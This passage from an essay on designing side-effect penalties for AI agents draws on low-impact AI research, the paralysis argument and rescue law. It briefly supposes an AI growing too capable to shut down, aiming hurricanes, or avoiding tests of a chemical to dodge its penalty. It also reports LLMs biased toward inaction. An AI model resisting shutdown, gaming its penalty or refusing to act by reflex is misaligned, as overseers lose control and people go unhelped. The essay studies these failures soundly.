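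Language models also differ from people in how they weigh actions against omissions. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked language models to emulate or advise on people's decisions. According to their preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, they used 22 dilemmas and compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When costs and benefits conflicted with moral rules, the models usually endorsed inaction and were more biased toward omission than the people were.

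A second study in the preprint, with 490 people, found the omission bias again. It also found that the models, except GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, so rewording the question could change their decision even when the physical action was the same. People did not show this tendency. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that in more naturalistic dilemmas, the models again showed both biases and the human participants showed neither.

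These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently. *OMIT the Action* (2026) also lists weaknesses in the 2025 evidence, including the use of only 13 paired stories, few model families, and scenarios taken from studies of humans. The newer paper uses five philosophical personas to find scenarios on which ethical positions conflict, and tests models from several vendors for omission bias.

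A model could classify every case correctly and still be biased toward omissions, because the bias concerns how much weight the line receives. If a designer used such a model to choose the scaling factors, the model might set $\beta_D$ too high relative to $\beta_A$, even by the standards of the people whose writing it learned from. The agent would then be too reluctant to harm one person to save many. If the model favored omissions even when acting would harm nobody, the agent might also be reluctant to close the sluice in world A.

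The tendency to answer "no" is a particular problem for barrier cases, because people can describe the same choice as keeping a protection or removing it. A model that answers "no" to "Should the agent keep the relay running?" advises a shutdown, but the same answer to "Should the agent stop the relay?" keeps the patients' alarms working. A designer could ask both questions and reject inconsistent answers, but consistency would not show that the model had classified the choice correctly.

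A safer approach might be to ask the model only for the facts that a written rule needs, such as who set up the relay, which server it runs on and whether it needs further support. People could check those answers against records, and the rule would stay the same however someone phrased the question. The designer would still have to write the rule and decide whether the company may still withdraw a favor that a clinic has come to depend on.

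## Unforeseeable consequences and the pull towards inaction

Whichever rule a designer chooses, the program must identify the harms that follow from the agent's actions. Over a long enough period, these harms are endless. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for low-impact AI. Physically, everything anyone does or doesn't do affects the whole future, and the differences grow with time.

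Arbital gives the example of twitching a thumb, which eventually exerts a minute force on atoms across the galaxy. A penalty that counts how many things the agent affects therefore reaches its maximum for every action. Measuring how far things move instead helps little in a chaotic system such as the weather, where tiny differences soon become large. Relative reachability has the same problem if each state records the position of every air molecule. Once the agent has moved at all, it can reach almost none of the exact states it could have reached by doing nothing.

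### When every action has the same penalty

Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, collected examples of this kind in a blog post, *test cases for impact regularisation methods*. In one, an AI has to cool a data center. It can cool it normally, do nothing, or start a new ice age, which cools the data center more efficiently and disturbs the air molecules just as much. Suppose normal cooling earns 10 and the ice age earns 12, and every action except the null action has the maximum penalty of 1. The totals are then:

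| Scaling factor $\beta$ | Do nothing | Cool normally | Start an ice age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| 11 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 13 | 0 | −3 | −1 |

The AI starts an ice age if $\beta$ is below 12 and does nothing if it is above 12. No value of $\beta$ makes it cool the data center normally, because starting an ice age and cooling normally get the same penalty, which never changes which of them scores higher.

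Armstrong and Levinstein also feared there might be no safe scaling factor. Even news that an AI had done something could spread and affect economic policy or the future of AI. A designer might start with a very high factor, lower it a million times while the AI did nothing, and then find that the next reduction produced dangerous behavior.

If the penalty has no maximum, distant effects instead add a large amount to it for every action except the null action. Nearby effects can still make one action better than another, but the agent will usually prefer to do nothing.

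Designers might not notice the problem during training. Arbital points out that an AI with a simple model of the world would think most of its actions leave most things alone, so the penalty would seem to work. By the time the AI discovered that its actions affect everything, it might have become too intelligent to shut down. It might then build a weather-control system so that its later actions would no longer disturb the weather.

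### Butterflies and aimed hurricanes

Yudkowsky observed on Arbital that if every action rearranges the atmosphere anyway, an AI might as well rearrange it to suit itself. A penalty already at its maximum gives the AI no reason to avoid causing a hurricane on purpose. In the AXRP interview, Filan asked Krakovna what separates a butterfly whose wings change next year's weather from someone who deliberately sends a hurricane into an important city, except that people care about one and not the other. She largely agreed with Shah that a useful measure can't be value-neutral.

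Measuring averages would handle the ice age, because an ice age changes the average motion of the air over whole regions. It would not handle another of Filan's cases, in which the AI directs hurricanes at industrial countries to stop them emitting greenhouse gases, because the number of hurricanes stays about the same and only their locations change.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest counting only the changes that someone could have predicted beforehand, a criterion that doesn't mention what people care about. They motivate this with an example in which an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter votes for a different candidate, partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits, and that vote decides the result. They think this should count as low impact, since all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close election.

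Their measure does this because it compares probabilities. If the AI can't tell how the voter will react, each candidate has a 1/2 probability of winning with either breakfast, so the penalty is 0. If the AI knows that apricots will change the result, one candidate's probability of winning goes from 0 to 1 and the penalty is at its maximum.

A weather simulation suggests that this criterion can separate the butterfly from the aimed hurricane. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which passed well off the US east coast in 2022. They searched for small changes to the starting weather that would bring the storm ashore two days later where Hurricane Sandy had struck in 2012. They found such changes, and the simulated storm was more intense than Sandy. They also tried 1,000 random changes of similar size, and none produced anything like it. The model was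 too coarse to represent the hurricane's core, so the details may not carry over to real storms.

A random change barely alters the forecast for any particular city, while the chosen change makes a strike there nearly certain within the model. Filan's two cases therefore differ in how far the agent can predict and select the outcome, which a program can measure without knowing whether people consider hurricanes bad. But steering a hurricane away from a city would change the probability of a strike just as much as steering one towards it, so a symmetric penalty would still treat them the same.

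Filan was also unsure whether the breakfast should be exempt. An agent that could settle many close calls might have a lot of influence over the world, even if each one could easily have gone the other way.

### The paralysis argument

People who think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it face a similar problem. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that this view implies everyone should do as little as possible. They consider that conclusion absurd and use it to challenge the view.

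MacAskill and Mogensen start from the factual premise that ordinary actions change who will exist. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a few milliseconds can determine which sperm fertilizes the egg. The resulting person affects others, who then have different children. Some of these people will cause fatal car accidents that would not otherwise have happened, and others will exist instead of people who would have caused one. MacAskill and Mogensen think the deaths caused and prevented by one trip may eventually number in the thousands or even millions. They consider chaos theory a distraction here, since chaotic systems can be orderly on a large scale and sometimes withstand small disturbances better than other systems do.

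The argument also needs three moral premises:

- Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it.
- Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide benefits of the same size.
- Reasons to benefit people oneself are no stronger than reasons to let them receive a benefit.

MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate the second premise with a pair of enchanted dice. Anyone who rolls them gains a dollar. A total below the average saves a life, and any other total kills someone. On the ordinary view, you should not roll the dice, because the chance of saving a life does not make up for the chance of killing someone.

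Staying at home differs from leaving the dice alone, however, because people will be harmed and helped whatever one does. The third premise matters here. It is supported by an example in which someone can use a vial of medicine to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. Clearly the five should get it, so providing a benefit personally does not have the extra weight that doing harm has.

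Suppose that going out and staying at home are each followed by unforeseeable harms of total size $H$ and unforeseeable benefits of total size $B$. With the scaling factors for harm done and harm allowed, and a weight of 1 for benefits, the totals are

$$\text{going out: } -\beta_D H + B \qquad\qquad \text{staying at home: } -\beta_A H + B$$

Staying at home is better by $(\beta_D - \beta_A)H$, because the benefits appear in both totals and cancel, leaving only the difference in harm. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* explains that assuming everyday actions do slightly more good than harm would not help. The surplus would have to exceed $(\beta_D - \beta_A)H$, and $H$ is enormous.

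The one-sided penalty with the do-nothing baseline, which left the agent free to close the sluice in world A, has the same structure. But a rescue that saves thousands of people changes the future more than most errands do, since the survivors will all go on to affect other people. If the penalty covered the next few centuries, it would include every later death that traced back to the rescue and none of the lives saved, so the one-sidedness that permitted the rescue would then prevent it.

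This pull towards inaction depends on treating inaction as the default, whereas Bennett's test compares each movement with all the alternatives. On that test, sitting still also seems to bring about the particular future that follows it, since most other movements would have avoided that future. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that sitting still may bring about the future as a whole but no single event in it, because each event might also have followed most of the alternatives. That seems doubtful for fatal accidents. If small changes affect who is on the road, most alternatives would have avoided any particular crash. A penalty with Bennett's average baseline would then be about as large for sitting still as for going out. But that baseline gives the wrong answers in the Immobility cases.

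### Limiting which harms count

The philosopher James Lenman holds that people should ordinarily ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen give a counterexample to one reading of this view, that people should ignore any outcome below a fixed probability. Someone is about to press a button that will give them a modest benefit but might kill one person, with a probability just below the threshold. They then learn that it might instead kill a million people, with the same probability. They clearly need to reconsider, so the size of the harm has to matter as well as its probability. A penalty based only on the largest change in any outcome's probability has the same fault, because that change is the same in both cases.

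Ignoring harms that result from a complicated causal chain does not work either. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a magician's box containing millions of mechanisms that nobody understands. Pressing a button on the box will somehow cause a person in the front row to die. Whoever presses it kills that person, even though the causal chain is complicated.

The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) reports David O'Brien's suggestion that the special constraint should cover only harms that people intend or use as a means. Shoppers do not intend the distant deaths, so they would be allowed to go out. But most people who accept the constraint also want it to cover Foot's Rescue II, where the death on the road is not a means to saving the five. The suggestion suits a side-effect penalty even less, because the penalty is meant to cover unintended effects.

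Unruh's reply is better suited to a side-effect penalty. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), she argues that when behavior does not increase anyone's risk of harm, judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The unforeseeable effects of a trip to the supermarket are as likely to help any given person as to harm them, so they give no extra reason to stay at home.

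For a designer, the difference comes down to when the program takes averages. Let $D_i(a)$ be 1 if person $i$ dies young after action $a$ and 0 otherwise. The program can compare outcomes and then average, or compare risks:

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(D_i(a) - D_i(\varnothing),\ 0\right)\right] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_i \max\left(P(D_i(a)=1) - P(D_i(\varnothing)=1),\ 0\right)$$

Suppose a million people each have a 1 percent chance of dying young whether or not the agent acts, but its action completely reshuffles who dies. Each person then has a 0.99 percent chance of dying young when they would have lived had the agent not acted. The first formula gives a penalty of 9,900 and the second gives 0. The second removes the pull towards inaction, but it uses the kind of averaging that failed in Krakovna's example of the person who might walk in and eat the sushi.

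MacAskill and Mogensen object to a related defense, which permits any action that leaves nobody worse off in expectation. In a case adapted from Kamm, a community considers buying an ambulance whose onboard AI will run over a pedestrian when this is necessary to save more people inside. Everyone is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance may improve everyone's chances of survival, but buying it still seems wrong.

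If the case also counts against Unruh, a designer can partly avoid it by calculating risks at every action instead of once at purchase. When the ambulance approaches a particular pedestrian, driving on greatly increases that person's risk, so the penalty applies.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer instead to accept that "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". Actions aimed at improving the distant future could then be justified by their effects on it. An agent built this way would have to prevent harm on the largest possible scale, which is nearly the opposite of a side-effect penalty's purpose.

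### Whether predictability is neutral

A filter based on predictability meets the strict test of neutrality, but Yudkowsky worried that it confuses the agent's knowledge of the world with the world itself. He asked whether such a filter would let an AI release poisons into the environment as long as it did not know who would be hurt.

The formula that compares risks gives a reassuring answer if the AI knows how dangerous the poison is. Suppose it will kill 100 people out of a million, and nobody can tell which. Each person's risk rises by 1 in 10,000, and these increases add up to 100 across the million people, the same total as for 100 named victims. The poison avoids a penalty only if the program ignores small increases in individual risk, which is the mistake that the button case exposes.

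The worry is more serious if the AI does not know that the chemical is poisonous. It then forecasts no increase in risk, so it receives no penalty. Testing the chemical could only add to the penalty for releasing it, which gives the AI a reason not to test. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the AI calculates the penalty with its own probability estimates, and they are not fully reassured by the argument that it would keep those estimates sound if it modified itself.

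They also considered judging impact afterwards, by whether the AI left traces. For example, someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no surviving record probably had little impact. This test would count a poisoning that left a record, even if nobody had foreseen it. But it would also count the breakfast that decided the election, and an observer with unlimited information might be able to detect any AI, however little it did.

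A designer could instead have a separate program make the forecasts, and penalize the AI for what it should have foreseen as well as what it did foresee. Someone would then have to decide how much testing to expect before the AI releases a chemical. The same question arises for Lenman's "ideally conscientious" person, since how much care such a person takes depends partly on what is at stake for others.

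The neutral alternative is to exempt only consequences that no one could predict, however careful they were. Weather forecasting may have such a limit. Palmer (2024), in *the real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, writes that forecasts seem to have a fixed time horizon, however small the initial uncertainty. But a laboratory can test for toxicity, so this standard would penalize an AI for every harm that some possible test would have revealed, even if no reasonable person would have thought to run that test.

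## What the law on rescue adds to causation

Courts also have to decide what someone should have foreseen, and that question decided a recent English case about a patch of ice. Lawsuits over failed rescues also test the baselines, because judges have to compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened.

Under the common law, the judge-made law of England and most of the United States, a stranger generally has no duty to rescue anyone. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, keeps this rule, according to Schwartz and Appel (2011) in *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties Under the Third Restatement*. People who have not created a risk of physical harm have no duty to protect others from it unless a listed exception applies. Schwartz and Appel are defense lawyers who think some of the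 exceptions go too far, but they accept the rule as settled law.

### The man in the trench

John Bigan ran a strip mine in Pennsylvania. One of his trenches held 8 to 10 feet of water between walls 16 to 18 feet high. In September 1957 Joseph Yania, who ran another mine, came to discuss business, and Bigan asked him to help start a pump. Yania jumped from the top of the wall into the water and drowned. His widow sued, claiming that Bigan had taunted and enticed Yania into jumping, had not warned him of the danger, and had not tried to rescue him.

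In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania assumed that all this was true and still rejected the claim. The judges thought that taunting might make someone liable for the death of a child, but not of an adult in full possession of his faculties. The water was as obvious to Yania as to Bigan, so Bigan had nothing to warn him about. Seeing Yania in danger gave Bigan a moral duty to rescue him, but no legal duty unless Bigan was legally responsible for putting him in danger.

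On the widow's account, Yania would have lived if Bigan had kept quiet. A one-sided penalty with a do-nothing baseline would therefore count the whole death against Bigan, but the court attributed the death to Yania's own decision to jump. To reproduce that result, a program would need a rule for when another person's choice relieves the agent of responsibility, and that rule would have to treat a child's choice differently from an adult's. Any agent that affects the world mainly by talking to people would face this problem. The legal scholar Seavey (1960), in *I am Not My Guest's Keeper*, agreed that Bigan had neither coerced nor deceived Yania, but wrote that the court's arguments "do not meet the issues".

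### Making matters worse

English judges now state the general rule as a contrast between making matters worse and failing to make them better. The UK Supreme Court applied it in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024).

Early one morning in March 2014, Martin Kendall skidded on black ice and rolled his car into a ditch. He had once worked spreading grit on icy roads and recognized the danger to other drivers, so he waved at passing traffic and then called the police. They arrived at 5:03, put out a "police slow" sign, swept up the debris and asked for a gritting truck without saying that it was urgent. Kendall left in an ambulance. At 5:26 the police left and took the sign with them. About twenty minutes later, Carl Bird skidded on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, and both men died.

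A police tribunal found the officers guilty of misconduct, and the Supreme Court called their failure a serious dereliction of their duty to the public. But to win compensation for negligence, Tindall's widow generally had to show that the police had made matters worse.

To decide whether the defendant had made things worse, the court compared the outcome with what would have happened if the defendant had never begun the activity behind the claim. It drew this baseline from earlier cases, including one from 1941 about a flood. A high tide had broken a sea wall, and a public board repaired it so inefficiently that the land stayed under water for 178 days, when competent workers would have needed 14. The landowners lost because the flood would have lasted at least as long without the board. A one-sided penalty with this baseline is also zero. If the baseline were what a competent board would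 have done, the penalty would cover 164 days of flooding.

The court's baseline lies somewhere between the do-nothing baseline, which goes back to when the agent was switched on, and the stepwise baseline, which goes back one action. It gives different results from the stepwise baseline in both directions:

| What happened | Compared with doing nothing at that moment | Compared with never starting the activity |
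|---|---|---|
| A driver parks on a hill and leaves the handbrake off | No worse | Worse |
| The police take away their own warning sign | Worse | No worse |
| A fire brigade turns off a building's sprinklers | Worse | Worse |
| A flood board repairs a wall too slowly | No worse | No worse |

The driver who leaves the handbrake off seems only to omit something, because doing nothing at that moment would also have left it off. The court solved this by considering the whole activity of driving. If the driver had not driven, there would have been no car to roll down the hill. The same approach excuses the removal of the sign, because there would have been no sign if the police had stayed away. In an earlier case, a highway authority painted "slow" on a road and let it wear off. The judges decided that this only returned the road to its original state.

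A designer who copied this baseline would have to decide where one activity ends and another begins. If the whole deployment counts as one activity, the baseline becomes the do-nothing baseline, and if each action counts as its own activity, it becomes the stepwise baseline. Treating each assigned task as an activity seems a reasonable compromise that needs no information about values. It resembles Krakovna's suggestion to restart the do-nothing baseline whenever the agent completes a task.

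The sprinkler case also shows how courts handle doubt about the baseline. A fire brigade turned off the sprinklers in a burning building, and the fire then destroyed the premises. The brigade was liable because it had the burden of proving that the building would have burned down anyway, and it could not. A penalty could include the same presumption. When the baseline forecast is uncertain, the program would assume that the victim would have been safe, so an agent could not excuse the damage it did by pointing to a disaster that only might have happened.

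### Keeping others from helping

Mrs. Tindall's best argument was that Kendall stopped warning drivers because the police came. He said that if they had never come, he would have kept trying to stop the traffic. Once they arrived, he naturally expected them to deal with the ice. By the time they drove away, other drivers had neither the police nor Kendall to warn them.

The UK Supreme Court accepted the principle behind this argument. Anyone who has deterred or prevented another person from helping someone must take reasonable steps to help, if they know or ought to know that they have done so and that help is needed. The judges saw no material difference between displacing a person who is protecting someone and displacing a protective object, such as a sprinkler. They also accepted that the arrival of the police had caused Kendall to stop.

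The claim failed because the police had no reason to know about Kendall's plans. He allegedly told the call handler that he had tried to flag down a van, but an injured man might do that to get help for himself. To the police, Kendall was "a victim, not a rescuer". The judges therefore separated whether the agent's conduct made the difference from whether the agent could have foreseen that it would, two questions that a baseline combines. An agent's forecasts can show what it foresaw, but what it ought to have foreseen depends on how much it should be expected to investigate. The untested chemical raised the same difficulty.

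The do-nothing baseline can miss a displaced rescuer, as it missed the human lifeguard whom the AI replaced. Suppose a struggling swimmer's friends would have gone in after her, but they see the AI's drone on its pad and stay on the beach. The drone is on its pad in the baseline too, so the comparison does not count the rescue that its presence prevented.

The court also had to decide who counts as another rescuer. In a 1997 case, the coastguard had allegedly sent a Royal Navy helicopter to the wrong area while a party of canoeists was in trouble at sea, and four children died. The judge thought it would be nonsensical to hold the coastguard liable for misdirecting the navy's helicopter but not its own. In *Tindall*, the Supreme Court decided he was wrong, because the coastguard and the navy were distinct legal persons. A designer would need a similar boundary for AI agents that work together.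 An agent would be carrying out a poor rescue if it misdirected its own subprogram, but preventing a good one if it misdirected another company's agent.

### Duties that depend on what came before

The common law does impose a duty to act on people who created the danger themselves. A man named Miller, who was sleeping in an empty house, lit a cigarette on his mattress. He told the police, in a statement Lord Diplock quoted in his judgment, that he woke to find the mattress on fire, went into the next room and went back to sleep. In *Regina Respondent and Miller Appellant* (1983), the House of Lords considered whether accidentally starting the fire and then deliberately leaving it together made him guilty of arson. According to the summary in *Regina v Miller*, they did. Lord Diplock saw no rational ground for exempting people who fail to take measures within their power against "a danger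 that one has oneself created".

When Miller woke up, he was in the same position as the driver approaching the red light. The do-nothing baseline would give him a reason to raise the alarm, but the stepwise baseline would not. The judges convicted him of the same offense as someone who sets a fire on purpose, rather than putting him in a special category between doing and allowing harm. In this they went further than many philosophers do about the morning poisoner who gives no warning.

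The *Restatement* has a similar rule in section 39, which applies even if the original act was blameless. As Schwartz and Appel explain, a golfer may hit a ball properly and then see someone step into its path. The golfer now owes that person a duty of reasonable care. The rule depends on causal history and not on fault, but it may be harder to program than that suggests. The *Restatement* drops the older contrast between acting and failing to act as potentially "misleading", and relies instead on whether someone's conduct "created a risk". The legal scholar Stapleton (2009) wrote that this concept only "superficially" appears to fix where the duty begins and ends.

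Starting a rescue can also create a duty. Under section 44, anyone who takes charge of a helpless person must use reasonable care and, if they stop, must not leave that person worse off than before. English law requires less. In the sprinkler case, the judges thought it would be strange to hold a rescuer liable for carelessly failing to save a drowning man who would have drowned anyway.

The stricter duty could discourage an AI agent from helping. Suppose the agent has a 40 percent chance of bungling a rescue, and the penalty is 10 for a bungled rescue and 0 for standing by. Trying to help has an expected penalty of 4, so the agent stands by, even though it would have a 60 percent chance of saving the victim. To avoid this, a designer could penalize only the harm that a rescue adds, as in the English rule, or also penalize standing by.

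A promise of help matters because people act on it. In one English case, a woman was having an asthma attack and her doctor called for an ambulance. It took 40 minutes, and the call handler said twice that it would arrive within a few minutes. Without those assurances, she would have gone to hospital by car and arrived before she stopped breathing. The ambulance service was liable for her brain damage. In another case, a woman told the police that her former partner was coming back to kill her. The call handler promised only to pass the message on. The police came too late to save her, and her family could not recover damages for negligence. The delay itself matters less in these cases than what the victim could reasonably conclude from the handler's words.

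Finally, some relationships create duties even when the defendant has done nothing to cause the danger. Section 40 of the *Restatement* lists carriers and passengers, innkeepers and guests, schools and students, landlords and tenants, and several others. Section 41 adds duties to protect outsiders from someone in one's charge. Parents, for example, must control their dependent children. Psychotherapists may have to act when a patient threatens someone, as the California Supreme Court decided in *Tarasoff* (1976).

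A program could look up who is whose landlord, but the physical facts don't explain why landlords belong on the list and neighbors do not. The *Restatement* also leaves courts free to add relationships to the list, and suggests family members as a likely candidate. To apply this exception, a designer would have to copy a society's decisions about who must look after whom, and keep the copy up to date.

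### The doctor and the interloper

Stopping medical treatment tests the same distinction, because a doctor who switches off a machine appears to act. In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the House of Lords had to decide whether doctors could lawfully stop the artificial feeding that kept Anthony Bland alive. He had been unaware of his surroundings for three and a half years when his case reached the courts.

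Lord Goff held in the House of Lords that when a doctor stops life support, this is an omission, no different from never having started it. The doctor allows the patient to die of an existing condition. An interloper who maliciously switches off the same machine may perform exactly the same act, but Lord Goff held that this "cannot possibly be categorised as an omission", because the interloper interferes with treatment that the doctor is giving.

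So far, this resembles the philosophers' question of who provided a barrier and who owned it. A program could check whether the person at the switch was the patient's doctor. But Lord Goff's deeper reason for treating withdrawal differently from a lethal injection was that stopping treatment may be consistent with a doctor's duty of care, while a lethal injection is, for reasons of policy, no part of that duty. For a patient who cannot express a wish, the duty depends on the patient's best interests. Another judge, Lord Browne-Wilkinson, reached a similar result in a different way. According to *Procedures on Withdrawal of Life Support Treatment*, he reasoned that if the doctors had no right to keep feeding Bland without his consent, they could not breach any duty by stopping.

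In both opinions, the doctors' legal position depends on what they owe the patient. Even if withdrawing treatment counts as an omission, a doctor who switched off a machine that a patient needed and wanted could still be breaking the law. To match this case, a side-effect penalty would therefore have to classify the withdrawal as an omission and also separate wrongful omissions from lawful ones, which requires information about the patient's interests or wishes.

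### Statutes that require easy rescue

Some legislatures have replaced the common-law rule with a duty to help when helping is easy. Vermont has had one since 1968. The Vermont General Assembly's *Emergency medical care* applies to anyone who knows that another person is "exposed to grave physical harm". They must give reasonable assistance if they can do so without endangering themselves or interfering with important duties to others, unless someone else is already helping. The maximum fine for a willful violation is $100. The statute also protects rescuers from being sued for damages unless they are grossly negligent or expect payment, which reduces the risk that fear of being held to a duty of care will deter people from helping.

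Section 323c of Germany's Criminal Code requires people to help in an accident, common danger or emergency if help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them in the circumstances. This applies in particular if they can help without considerable danger to themselves and without breaching another important duty. The maximum penalty is a year in prison or a fine. Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* reports that a local court fined bystanders between €2,400 and €3,600.

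French law is much harsher. Under article 223-6 of the penal code, anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in peril, when they could do so without risk to themselves or others, faces up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000. They can help personally or by calling for help, but French courts require both if the situation demands it. The justice ministry set out these rules in reply to *Soins en urgence à des personnes accidentées sur la voie publique* (Brugnera, 2018), a parliamentary question about whether rescuers needed better legal protection. Another paragraph of the article, which the Cour de cassation (2013) considered in a case about abuse, sets the same penalties for failing to prevent certain crimes. A 2018 amendment in the Assemblée nationale raised the maximum to seven years and €100,000 when the victim is under 15, and the new law took effect that August (Ministère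 de la Justice, 2018).

These statutes require rescue without treating the bystander as the cause of the harm. According to the French ministry, rescuers have done their duty even if their efforts fail. A bystander who does nothing can be guilty whatever happens to the victim, but owes the victim damages only if the failure to help made the victim's condition worse. A designer could likewise penalize an agent for failing to help without deciding whether the agent caused the outcome.

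The statutes also group wrongs differently from the philosophers. Since 2017, section 323c has had a second paragraph on people who obstruct those giving or trying to give help, and the Deutscher Bundestag reworded the section's heading to name both offenses. Prittwitz (2018) notes in *Strafschärfung als Kriminalpolitik* that the penalty is the same as for not helping. Article 128 of the *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937* (1937) goes further, setting one maximum, three years in prison, for failing to help a person one has injured, failing to help anyone in immediate danger of death, and hindering others from helping. Prosecutors may also be able to bring a more serious charge against someone who caused the injury or blocked the rescue, but these two provisions don't support the idea that removing someone's protection must always carry a heavier penalty than standing by.

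### The duty as a formula

The statutes differ in detail, but one rule fits them fairly well. Let $x$ be a possible outcome for the person in danger, $h(x)$ how bad it is, and $P(x \mid a)$ its probability if the bystander takes action $a$. The expected harm is

$$H(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid a)\, h(x)$$

Let $\varnothing$ mean standing by, and let $C(a)$ be the cost of the rescue, including any danger to the rescuer or to others. The bystander must help if some available action $a$ satisfies

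$$H(\varnothing) \ge h^*, \qquad H(a) < H(\varnothing), \qquad C(a) \le c^*$$

The threshold $h^*$ limits the duty to grave dangers, and $c^*$ limits it to easy rescues. A value-neutral penalty could compute only some of the terms:

| Term | Could a neutral penalty compute it? |
|---|---|
| The probability of each outcome, with and without the rescue | Yes, from a model of the world |
| Whether somebody else will help | Yes, as part of the forecast for standing by |
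| How bad each outcome is | No, though lost options might serve as a substitute |
| The task reward that the agent gives up | Yes, from its reward function |
| The danger to other people | No, because it also depends on how bad outcomes are |
| Important duties owed to others | No |
| The two thresholds | No, someone has to choose them |

A Vermont law shows how badness can vary while the physical event stays the same. FindLaw's *No duty to aid* (2024) reproduces a section under which a terminally ill patient who takes a lethal dose of medication does not count as "exposed to grave physical harm", so nobody present has a duty to stop the patient. If a healthy person swallowed the same drug by mistake, the duty would presumably apply. A forecast of the drug's effect on the body cannot distinguish these cases.

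Measuring harm by lost options is more dangerous in the rescue formula than in an ordinary side-effect penalty. This measure counts eradicating a disease as a harm. The one-sided penalty left the agent free to sabotage an eradication campaign, but the rescue formula would require the sabotage if the burden on the agent were no more than $c^*$. Raising $h^*$ does not reliably prevent this, because the measure only weakly distinguishes trivial losses from catastrophes. An agent with a duty to rescue therefore needs better information about harm than one that is only free to help.

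The threshold $c^*$ makes this rule different from a penalty on harm allowed. Suppose that each death the agent allows adds 10 to its penalty. To save 1,000 people from a flood, it would give up any task worth less than 10,000, and to save a million people, any task worth less than 10 million. Under the formula, it never has to give up more than $c^*$, however many people are in danger. But the duty ends abruptly at that limit. If $c^*$ is 5, an agent must give up 4.9 to save one person but need not give up 5.1 to save a million.

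The size of the penalty matters too. Vermont's maximum fine is the same whether one person is in danger or fifty. A designer who used a fixed penalty would have to set it above $c^*$. If $c^*$ is 5 and the penalty is 3, an agent that loses 4 by rescuing someone does better to accept the penalty and let the person die. The Vermont legislature could choose a small fine because most people have other reasons to help.

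### Whether the duty has a limit

Thomas Babington Macaulay, who led the drafting of a criminal code for British India in the 1830s, thought that nobody could draw the line satisfactorily. He accepted that a rich man who lets a beggar starve at his feet is a bad man. But he asked whether, if the rich man is a murderer for refusing a little copper, he is also a murderer for refusing a thousand rupees, and whether a poor man is a murderer if he does not share his rice. Macaulay also imagined a surgeon in Calcutta who declines to travel hundreds of miles to Meerut for an operation that nobody else can perform.

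His solution was to punish an omission only when it was already unlawful on other grounds. Suppose a traveler drowns because nobody told him that a river was too high to cross. A guide the traveler had hired, or an official posted there to warn people, could be guilty of murder for deliberately keeping silent, but a stranger could not. This rule avoids having to choose $c^*$, but only by relying on contracts and official duties, which are themselves norms.

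Macaulay's argument is strongest against treating a failure to rescue as murder. A somewhat arbitrary line does less harm if the penalty is a $100 fine. The easy-rescue statutes also excuse the surgeon, since hardly anyone would call the journey to Meerut easy. They do not specify how much copper the rich man must give. Legislators left that to judges, who can decide what is "reasonable" after hearing the facts. A designer who wants the agent to decide for itself has to set the amount beforehand.

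Richard Epstein, an American legal scholar, argued in the 1970s that even a duty limited to easy rescues would expand to other cases. Suppose a charity asks someone for $10 to save a starving child in a country at war. The donor would not miss the money and the child will die without it, so the donation seems to meet the conditions for an easy rescue. There are many such children, and the charity can ask again tomorrow. If the law can compel someone to rescue a drowning stranger because the rescue is easy, Epstein saw no principled way to stop it from compelling these gifts too, and so no clear line between liberty and obligation.

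Ernest Weinrib, a Canadian legal scholar, answered in 1980 that the duty stays within bounds if it applies only in emergencies and only when the rescue would not seriously inconvenience the rescuer. A drowning person needs help at once from whoever is there, and no public program can organize it in time. Hunger is a continuing condition that affects many people, and any number of donors could relieve it. Governments can deal with it through taxes and welfare, which spread the burden more fairly than a lawsuit against one potential donor.

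Weinrib's answer works well for human passers-by, whose duty to rescue stays small because they may come across only a few emergencies in their lives. It works less well for an AI system that exchanges messages with millions of people. Suppose the system detects 10,000 emergencies a day, and each rescue reduces its task reward by 0.01. Each loss is far below a threshold of 5, but the losses total 100 a day, so the duty is no longer small.

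A designer could add a limit on the total:

$$\sum_i C(a_i) \le c_{\text{total}}$$

where $a_i$ is the rescue in emergency $i$. The agent would then sometimes have to choose whom to help, and for that it would again need to compare harms. The costs also fall on different people. A passer-by who stops to help gives up their own time, while an AI agent gives up the work of the person who is using it. That person might reasonably accept a delay of a few seconds to call an ambulance, but not the loss of a day's work to a stream of strangers' emergencies.

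The legal scholar David Hyman counted documented rescues and failures to rescue in the United States, where most states impose no general duty to rescue. He found only one or two verified cases a year in which people could easily and safely have rescued a stranger and did not, compared with hundreds of verified rescues. Many of those rescues were so dangerous that no easy-rescue statute would have required them. News reports and award records are imperfect evidence, since a failure to rescue may leave no witness, but the difference is so large that missing cases are unlikely to reverse it.

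Hyman's counts suggest that the common law's rule does little harm because people usually help without being made to. An AI agent with only a task reward and a side-effect penalty has no separate motive to help. Under the same rule, it would leave the sluice in world A open whenever closing the sluice would delay its task.

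## How much value information a workable penalty needs

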